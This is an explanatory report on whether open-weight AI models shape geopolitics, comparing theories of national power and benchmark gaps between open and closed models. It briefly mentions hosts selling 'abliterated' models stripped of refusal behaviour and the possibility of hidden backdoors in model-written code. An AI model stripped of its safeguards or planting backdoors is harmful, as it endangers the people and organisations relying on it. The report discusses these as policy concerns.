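# Do open-weight AI models shape geopolitics, or only how startups and companies adopt AI?

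## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Others publish the file, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. These published models are called open-weight. The most capable models are closed and come from American companies. The best open-weight models came almost entirely from China through the summer of 2026, and observers disagree about what that means for relations between states.

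Both sides assume that AI affects national power. At a June 2025 hearing of the US House select committee on China (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that leadership in AI may well determine the future balance of power. The two sides disagree about which models affect national power.

On the narrow view, the strongest closed models drive the economic and military consequences of AI, while open-weight models mainly affect adoption, meaning which supplier startups and some enterprises choose and how much they pay.

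On the broad view, open-weight models also change the power, dependence or behaviour of states. A country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models, even if a rival has better ones. Tech Policy Press calls open-source AI one of the "primary arenas" of geopolitical competition. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, write that the winner gains a say in "whose tech stack the world will run on" and leverage over the countries that come to depend on it.

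The narrow view is implied more often than stated. Much of its reasoning appears in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert expects closed models to dominate where users keep presenting new problems, and open ones to spread through repetitive automation. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes companies dividing their work this way, using cheap open models for summaries and customer service and premium models for the hardest problems. Lambert himself does not take the narrow view. He also expects governments to turn to open models because they will not want one or a few companies to hold such powerful tools.

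### Two claims inside the narrow view

The narrow view combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The frontier claim is that consequences for economies and armies come from closed frontier models. The adoption claim is that open-weight models affect little beyond startups and some enterprises. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier excludes unreleased models.

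The frontier claim and the adoption claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a closed American model gives the United States a decisive advantage in cyber operations, while twenty governments build their tax and health services on a Chinese open-weight model. The frontier claim is then true, but the adoption claim is false. Now suppose open-weight models matter only to companies, but national strength depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, than on who has the best model. In that case, the adoption claim is true and the frontier claim is false.

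A purely commercial effect could also turn into a military one. Palladium points out that research and training can account for more than half of a major lab's computing costs. A firm that only hosts another developer's open-weight model avoids that expense and can undercut the labs that pay it. If the labs then invest less in new models, the magazine argues, American military supremacy may suffer. Whether cheap hosting takes enough business from closed labs to change what they invest is an empirical question. But because of this possible link, evidence that companies adopt open-weight models cannot by itself settle the dispute in favour of the narrow view.

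### Weights, licences and tokens

An open-weight model has weights that outsiders can download and run, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer publishes the training data. "Open-source" is a stricter term, and people use it inconsistently. Lim and Wen use it for models that come with their code and training data as well. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that follows software developers, reserves "fully open" for models whose licence the Open Source Initiative has approved, so its definition depends on legal terms rather than data.

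Licences for open-weight models vary widely. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes Alibaba releasing a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence and the large version under terms that restrict commercial use. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) and co-host Florian Brand explain that Amazon's Ergo carries a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable use policy. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, so it is uncertain how far such terms are binding.

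A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The user sends text and gets text back, but never receives a copy of the model.

AI companies measure usage and set prices in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Inference means running a trained model. Training happens once per model, while inference happens every time somebody uses it, so a country that lacks the means to train a leading model may still be able to run one.

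A derived model is an open-weight model that somebody has trained or adapted further. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that within every size class the best derived models repeatedly match or beat the official releases, so the version a developer publishes sets a minimum for what users can get out of the model.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer of the weaker model puts millions of questions to the stronger one and trains on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google's small open Gemma models, for example, are distilled from its closed Gemini. American labs accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models without permission, an accusation that RedMonk calls unsubstantiated. This matters to the dispute because if Chinese open-weight models owed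 most of their ability to distillation, their strength would be a by-product of the most advanced closed models. Lambert thinks distillation helps the Chinese labs but will not decide the balance of capabilities.

Models are also only one layer of what engineers call the AI stack, which consists of energy, chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* calls them "just one sliver" of it. A government that holds a model's weights may still need another country's chips to run them.

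### Three ways to use an open-weight model

The same open-weight model can reach a user by three routes, and the developer keeps a different amount of control over each.

The simplest route is the developer's own service. The developer receives every prompt, sets the price and can change or withdraw the model at will. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. In the meantime, it was effectively a closed model. Access also depends on the developer's computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded that capacity. The developer's government can cut off access too. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*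 (2026) notes that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's closed Fable and Mythos models about a month before the K3 launch.

Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model on their own servers. The host receives the prompts and sets the price. The developer cannot shut off access and can control use only through its licence. The host can also alter the model. Lambert lists two companies that sell access to "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A customer abroad who uses a hosted model depends less on the developer but becomes dependent on the host and the government that regulates it. For example, a German firm that uses a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot on American servers has little to fear from Moonshot but more to fear from the US government.

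The last route is to run the model on one's own machines. Moonshot's page for the model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such files, gives the commands (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The developer cannot see how the model is used or withdraw it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk judged its equally large predecessor impractical to run locally, so in practice this route suits governments and big companies with data centres, or anyone content with a much smaller model.

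An open-weight model still reflects decisions its developer made before release. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Lambert's observation that many companies refuse to use Chinese models even on their own hardware. Because the training data is secret, nobody can rule out that a model will put backdoors in the code it writes or bring political values into a business. The developer can also limit what the model can do, but only before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The developer also decides whether there will be an open-weight successor. Meta built a worldwide following for its open-weight Llama models but at first kept the next family, Muse Spark, closed, which left Llama's users with files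 that were soon out of date.

### What would count as shaping geopolitics

People disagree partly because "geopolitics" is a loose word. An open-weight model shapes geopolitics if it changes the balance of power between states, which states depend on which, or what governments do.

The standard worry about relative power is that a rival will download a model it could not have built. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned in *Geopolitical Considerations* that "countries of concern" could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities. A civilian version of this did happen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) records that many Chinese labs built their first language models on top of Llama. This passes the test only if it left China stronger than it would otherwise have been, which is unclear because Chinese labs were training competitive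 models of their own within about two years.

Dependence is easier to observe. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, the policy analyst Dean Ball reports that foreign governments already distrust American closed models because they fear that a US president in a dispute with, say, Brazil could switch off the public services that run on them. Downloading a model removes that threat, but its users still rely on someone else to make the next version. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists name in their papers, describes researchers moving from OpenAI's GPT to Alibaba's Qwen or to DeepSeek and concludes that scientific dependence is "being distributed rather than dissolved."

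The clearest example of a change in government behaviour is an order in an annual US defence bill, which Lawfare describes, to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. This test is the easiest to pass because such acts are on the public record, but it is also the weakest evidence of real influence because a government can act on a mistaken belief. The order shows that legislators thought DeepSeek's models mattered, and they may have been reasoning by analogy with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that Washington had earlier forced out of American networks.

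### From Llama to Kimi K3

Researchers routinely published model weights in the 2010s, and closed models became the norm only as the commercial stakes rose. The present dispute began in 2023 with Meta's Llama. After the first version leaked, two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about its potential for fraud and malware, VentureBeat reported at the time. Llama 2 followed the same year, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls it the first open model to approach the frontier. At this stage, open-weight AI was largely an American export.

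DeepSeek changed that on January 20, 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in US history. President Trump called the release a "wake up call," as Thierer later recalled in testimony to Congress.

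According to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), Qwen had replaced Llama as the usual starting point for open research by July 2025, and Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads that summer.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, the opening day of a Shanghai conference at which Xi Jinping pledged to provide AI as an "international public good." It published the model's weights ten days later. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the weights as a gift to less developed nations. Chip shares fell in the United States and South Korea, and within a week of the weights' release the White House had floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

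### Who makes the leading models in December 2026

The leading closed models are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on December 3 in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the top American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

| Developer | Country | Current model | Access |
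|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra line | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, November 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5.3 | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8-Max | Open-weight, largest version under a restrictive licence |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight |
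| Amazon | US | Ergo | Open-weight, December 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | Open-weight, November 2026 |
| Reflection AI | US | Beam | Open-weight, October 2026 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | Open-weight |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open-weight |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight |

Most of the American entries are new, and they complicate the broad view's premise that nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese. That was a fair description through the summer. Since Ergo's release on December 1, a Chinese model has ranked first and an American one second, at least on the general index that Lambert cites. In results Amazon (2026) published with the model, Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on the company's private coding tests but loses to it on most of the public ones.

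Lambert attributes the release partly to Amazon's customers, who want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. It is unclear whether the American recovery will last. Lambert and Brand doubt that revenue-sharing licences will bring in enough to pay for successors, and Nvidia has promised its next large open model, Nemotron 4 Super, but not until the first quarter of 2027.

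## Arguments from theory about how AI becomes national power

China's lead in open-weight models matters to geopolitics only if such models can make a country stronger, weaker or more dependent. Writers disagree about how AI does this. Some think power goes to the country with the most capable model, others to the country that uses AI most widely, and others to the country that controls everyone else's access to AI. Lambert's account is more commercial and deals with which customers will pay for which models.

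### A lead at the frontier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that national power depends on leading at the frontier in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His premise is that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research. A leading lab could then run millions of copies at once and make a decade of progress in a year or less. A lab that reached this point slightly earlier than others would pull far ahead, and its government could use the lead to build weapons and hacking tools before any rival could counter them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, applies similar reasoning to a race between an American lab and a Chinese one.

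Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a lead could be decisive, but they doubt that anyone could reach it without interference, because rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the leading project first. They also want governments to keep the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists, much as they guard fissile material. By that reasoning, publishing the weights of a dangerous enough model would itself have geopolitical consequences.

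The frontier account needs two premises: that a lead grows, and that whoever holds it can use it in time.

Discussing the first premise on Interconnects, Ball and Lambert both expected the gap between American closed models and open ones to widen, because advantages in computing power, data and talent compound. But Lambert could not explain why it had not widened more already, when the leading American companies spend perhaps ten times as much as the Chinese labs for a model that is only a little better. Ball sometimes thinks the lead is larger than benchmarks show. Lambert also expects the gains from automated research to level off, because people who can put a hundred AI engineers to good use may not be able to do the same with ten thousand.

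The scenarios barely discuss open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the omission. Aschenbrenner mentions open models but expects "far more divergence ahead" because the leading labs do nearly all the important research and have stopped publishing it. *AI 2027* mentions open source once, in passing. In the comments, the post's author pointed out to Kokotajlo that in February 2028 of the scenario, a closed model can plan the release of an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by about a year, anyone could download that ability in February 2029, yet the scenario never mentions this possibility.

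Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an explosion of AI-run research "it is so long that it means irrelevance." He thought that by the time the open models caught up, the leading government would have far stronger systems that could find the terrorists and counter their weapons, though he was not confident of this.

The disagreement depends on how fast AI research moves. A follower three months behind now lacks three months of progress, but if automation made research ten times faster, the same lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The lag itself would grow if the follower didn't speed up too. A short lag today therefore does not refute Kokotajlo's claim that leads compound. If the lag stayed short in calendar time even after closed labs had automated most of their research and sped up greatly, that would count against the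 claim, though it would still leave open whether a brief lead is enough.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that a short lead in AI would be decisive. He sees no point at which the race is won, and notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Armed forces also need models that have been tested, certified and built into their systems, and certification for the most sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months. A lead of a few months could expire before any unit received the model. Graylin concludes that only an untested, all-out first strike could exploit so short a lead, and that the other side would retaliate. A defender of the frontier account could answer that a government that believed it had a few months of superiority would waive its own certification rules, and that hacking needs far less preparation than a strike.

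Graylin also cites the case of Anthropic's closed Mythos model, which caused alarm in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched it in tests he points to. This is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI is also an American company with closed models, so the United States kept its lead even though Anthropic lost its own.

### Diffusion through an economy

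Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country's rise depends on how quickly it spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. Such a technology, of which electricity is the standard example, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and works together with other technologies. Ding explains in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that because nearly every industry can adopt it, the gains from wide adoption are far larger than those from dominating one industry. He thinks the search for a decisive invention is a mistake. His argument differs from the older theory that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors," in Daniel Drezner's words as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory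 to Hegemony*.

His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, which *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews. Britain led the first because it had many engineers who could install and adapt machines across different trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and overtook Britain. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, while American firms used computers across more of the economy. In each case the winner had what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning schools, institutes and degrees that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

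People who use Ding's theory often overlook its limits. Ding told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was trying to explain only how technology, if it was the main cause of Britain's rise, made Britain the leader in productivity. Extending the theory to military power takes a further argument, which Ding and Allan Dafoe make in *Engines of Power* (2021). Using electricity as their case, they argue that a general-purpose technology changes armies broadly but slowly, and favours the armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

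If Ding is right, the narrow view's two claims are hard to reconcile, because they treat adoption by firms as separate from national power, while in his theory adoption by firms is how a country gains economic power. Suppose an open-weight model lets thousands of insurers, machine shops and clinics automate work for which they would never have paid a closed lab. Without doing anything political, they would together raise national productivity, and with it the resources a government can tax or spend on its army. Michael Frank of the Wilson Center expects the vast majority of AI's future economic growth to come from applications, and most applications to run on open models. If his forecast is wrong and firms do most of this work with closed models, open-weight models could matter little even if Ding is right.

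Ding's theory is also a problem for many people who hold the broad view. In his theory, the country that puts a model to use gains from it, so an American insurer that uses Alibaba's Qwen adds to American productivity, not Chinese. Ding also judges the United States better prepared than China to train the people who will put models to use. Taken alone, his theory implies that Chinese open-weight models may strengthen China's rivals.

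For this to add to Chinese power, use abroad must also benefit the country where the model was made. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes one way this could happen. Low prices and published weights bring users, widespread use drives improvements, and the better models bring more users. The loop is weaker for downloaded models than for an online service because, as Graylin notes, the Chinese labs cannot follow in detail how people use a model on their own machines. They learn instead from derived models and published fixes, which American labs can also study.

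Ding answers objections from several reviewers in a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*. Drezner argues that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that the benefits arrive decades after the choices that produced them. Ding replies that researchers can already estimate from patents how widely a technology is likely to spread, and that governments can at least use his theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away foreign students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. David Kang contends that size matters more. China has four times America's population, so it can match America's GDP with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan reached about 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per person, but it later fell further behind. China's GDP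 is now around 65% of America's, and its efficiency gap with America is much wider than Japan's was.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread, a question Ding leaves unanswered. Every earlier technology in Ding's book needed people to install and adapt it, which is why the supply of engineers decided the outcome. If AI agents can do that work themselves, a country short of engineers could catch up quickly by renting or downloading them. The advantage might then go to whoever has the best agents and the most chips, and the diffusion and frontier accounts would begin to converge.

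The theory is hard to test because the effects it predicts take a long time to appear. Flat productivity figures in 2026 are only weak evidence against it, since electricity took decades to show its effects. Stronger evidence against it would be finding, some years from now, that countries that used AI widely had grown no faster than similar countries that confined it to a few industries.

### Control of chokepoints

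A country can also gain power by controlling something that others cannot do without. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out this idea in 2019 and called it "weaponized interdependence". They observed that global networks such as banking and the internet run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, disconnected a group of Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

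A closed AI model works like such a hub. Every request passes through the provider's servers, and the provider must obey its government. There are also few providers. Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three companies handle about 88% of American enterprises' production use of AI through APIs. He works for Reflection, which makes open-weight models, so he has an interest in this argument. The fear of a cut-off grew after the US government withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026. Gee's *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026) describes this as the first time a model went offline on national security grounds.

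Running downloaded weights on one's own hardware removes both kinds of leverage. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says many countries are looking at open-weight models because nobody can take them away, and he expects the shift to hurt American soft power. The same reasoning applies inside the United States, where Ball calls open weights an "insurance policy" against a government's power to regulate any commercial relationship. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) extends the argument to armed forces, on the grounds that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network that depends on a single supplier.

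But a developer that publishes its weights gives up the same leverage. Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese model running in a Brazilian ministry's data centre any more than Washington can. The chokepoint account therefore suggests that open-weight models will weaken American control over other countries without giving China the same control. People who expect China to gain leverage from its open models have to identify some other way in which those countries would depend on it.

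One possible source of national power is control over the supply of new model versions. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to allow the free release of basic models, review the strongest ones and keep the most sensitive inside China. A country that had built its services on Chinese models might then be unable to get the next generation. Jaipragas (2026), in *Open or closed AI*, interprets recent signals from Washington and Beijing to mean that both are willing to deny the rest of the world access to frontier models, and advises smaller states not to pick a side early.

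The other candidate is the supply of chips to run a downloaded model, where the United States has the stronger position. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security, however, argues that China's progress with open-weight models has exposed the limits of a decade of American policy built on controlling access to key technologies.

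However, the threat to cut off a closed service gives more leverage in a crisis than the threat to withhold new chips or model versions, because it takes effect faster. A provider can cut off a closed service in an afternoon. A country denied new chips or versions keeps what it has, and its AI becomes outdated over months or years, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

If this account is right, governments that fear a cut-off will turn to models they can run themselves, even when those models are somewhat worse. If they keep buying closed American services after the withdrawals of 2026, either they are less afraid than they say or they consider the better models worth the risk. Stronger evidence against the account would be a government that lost access to a closed model, switched to a downloaded one and found that the replacement could not do the same work.

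### Two markets

In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert argues that coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, have created the first large market in which users will keep paying much more for better intelligence. Someone whose output depends on such an agent has little reason to use a weaker one. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. Closed labs can also serve these users better because they design the model, the surrounding software and the servers to work together, while an open model has to run on many different set-ups. Lambert expects a few closed labs to form an oligopoly, much like today's cloud providers.

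Open models would spread differently. A company finds one that is good enough for a particular task, adapts it and leaves it in place because switching is expensive. Competition among hosts keeps the price low. Many companies would share the income from this market, so none would grow as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert expects the market to be worth far more than the two labs combined, but to take much longer to develop.

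If he is right, open models' share of AI computing should rise steadily at the big cloud companies and specialist hosts, while closed labs keep the most demanding users. Heavy users of coding agents moving to cheaper open models while closed ones were still clearly better would weaken his view, as would the open share ceasing to grow.

Critics doubt that the premium can last. Open models near the frontier threaten the labs' whole business of charging extra for higher intelligence, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks popular apps and efficient servers alone cannot justify the labs' valuations if China keeps supporting open models. Lambert replies that the labs have many ways to stay ahead. Even if raw intelligence stopped mattering, they could compete on speed or energy use, and he expects them to delay releasing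 their best models to outside developers, partly to hinder distillation. He also wrote in an April 2026 essay that he expects open models to fall short in some areas but not all.

Open models are also hard to fund. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but, as Artzi notes, training a model requires expensive chips and electricity as well. He thinks Chinese industrial policy may fill the funding gap, although outsiders cannot tell how much state support the Chinese labs receive. If Chinese policy does fill it, the division between the two markets depends partly on the Chinese government's decisions, so the state plays a role even in this account, the most commercial of the four.

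Lambert's account also supports the narrow view less than it first appears to. He says the open market tracks the spread of AI through the entire economy, and Ding thinks that spread decides which countries rise. If both men are right, closed labs will earn the most visible profits, while much of the slow gain in national productivity will come from open models. Someone who accepts Lambert's two markets can hold the narrow view only by rejecting Ding's theory, or by supposing that a decisive lead at the frontier will come before the spread of AI has had time to matter.

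### Who holds each view

It is hard to find anyone who states the whole narrow view in print. Kokotajlo comes closest in his replies on LessWrong, where he expects closed systems to transform the economy and the military while open models trail too far behind to affect the outcome. Aschenbrenner makes a similar prediction. But both make the frontier claim, and neither argues that open models matter mainly to startups. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, is nearest to the adoption claim. It lists what China gains from open release for now as "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue," but then adds that cheap open models also challenge the high-priced American labs, which might suit Beijing.

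The broad view has many declared supporters. Osaji (2026) states it most plainly in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, writing that China, unlike the United States, recognises that a country could lead in AI without having the strongest model. He argues that Beijing plans data centres and pools computing power, which keeps costs low enough for Chinese companies to give their models away, and that the aim is wide use abroad. Williams (2026) is more cautious in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, writing that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) writes that Washington is missing a second race, over diffusion. She adds that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as cost and access, so any geopolitical effect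 there would be unintended by the users.

Some Chinese writers agree. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to use open-source technology and low prices to win commercial and geopolitical influence in third countries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit* argues that China should attract early adopters with open-source releases and then write its technology into international standards, as the United States did with the protocols that run the internet.

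Supporters of the broad view disagree on whether China planned this. Osaji describes a deliberate strategy. Graylin, who also thinks wide deployment matters more than having the best model, sees companies competing for survival, with Alibaba publishing Qwen to sell cloud services and DeepSeek publishing its models to attract researchers. The difference affects how long the supply of open models will last. A company that publishes its weights to win customers may stop once it has them, while a government that wants influence abroad has a reason to keep funding their release.

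## Benchmark measurements of the gap between open and closed models

The size of the gap matters to both positions, because the frontier claim holds only if closed models are clearly ahead, and the broad view holds only if open-weight models are good enough for governments to build on. Estimates made in 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, and much of that spread comes from different definitions and measures of the lag.

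### How to compute a lag

Raschka's December 2026 comparison uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index places models released years apart on a single scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the lag as the number of days between when the first closed model with an equal or higher score became publicly available and when the open model's weights became public.

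Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach that level, on September 1, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

A model's lag at release is fixed, but the current lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Release-day figures therefore show open-weight models when their lag is smallest. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on June 9. Ergo's lag was 175 days when Amazon published the weights on December 1, and 177 days on December 3.

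Release-day lags show no steady trend in Raschka's data. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and counting from then gives only 52 days. That is the better figure for a company that just wants to rent the model, but a government that wanted its own copy had to wait for Moonshot to release the weights.

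These figures all measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago closed models were where open ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The forward-looking gap is usually more interesting, but it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026. Using only the trends of the fastest Chinese labs moved the expected date to late December 2026.

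The forecast may have been too pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November 4, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview. Together, these results would make the gap seven months. But scaling01 used a different index, on which Chinese models do worse.

### Epoch AI's index and Mozilla's task lengths

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months because the best models eventually solve nearly everything in them. As a result, no single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Researchers get around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. They can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using results from other models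 tested on both.

The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in this way. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For every day in the period, the group took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Averaging over every day captures the gap as it grows and shrinks, including the stretches just before a new release.

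The rule favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the test results, and an open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of them. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also reports that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, so 8 points equals roughly seven months of progress. The headline figure of four months is therefore probably closer to a lower bound than a central estimate.

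Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure using different data. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to do software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. In its fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

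The fit is less reliable than its precision suggests. It shows open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would overtake closed models in about 11 months. By contrast, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models on Epoch's index never meet. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction. METR has also tested few of the relevant models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post, noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for a November 2025 version of Kimi K2.

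### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The longest official estimate of the gap is about eight months. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields shortly after the model's release in April. CAISI (2026) judged it to be at the level of GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
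|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
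| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI calculates the overall score using the simplest form of item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

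GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10 to the power of 460/400). If V4 solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On an easy task, the rates would be 90% for V4 and 99% for GPT-5.5, and few users would notice the difference.

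Only one individual result shows a gap that large, a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 got everything right. Its odds of success were about five times V4's on the hacking test and only 1.3 times V4's on FrontierScience. The other gaps are smaller partly because a benchmark score includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither does, which hides some of the difference on the tasks in between. The figure of 14 applies to a single task and is not a ratio of test scores.

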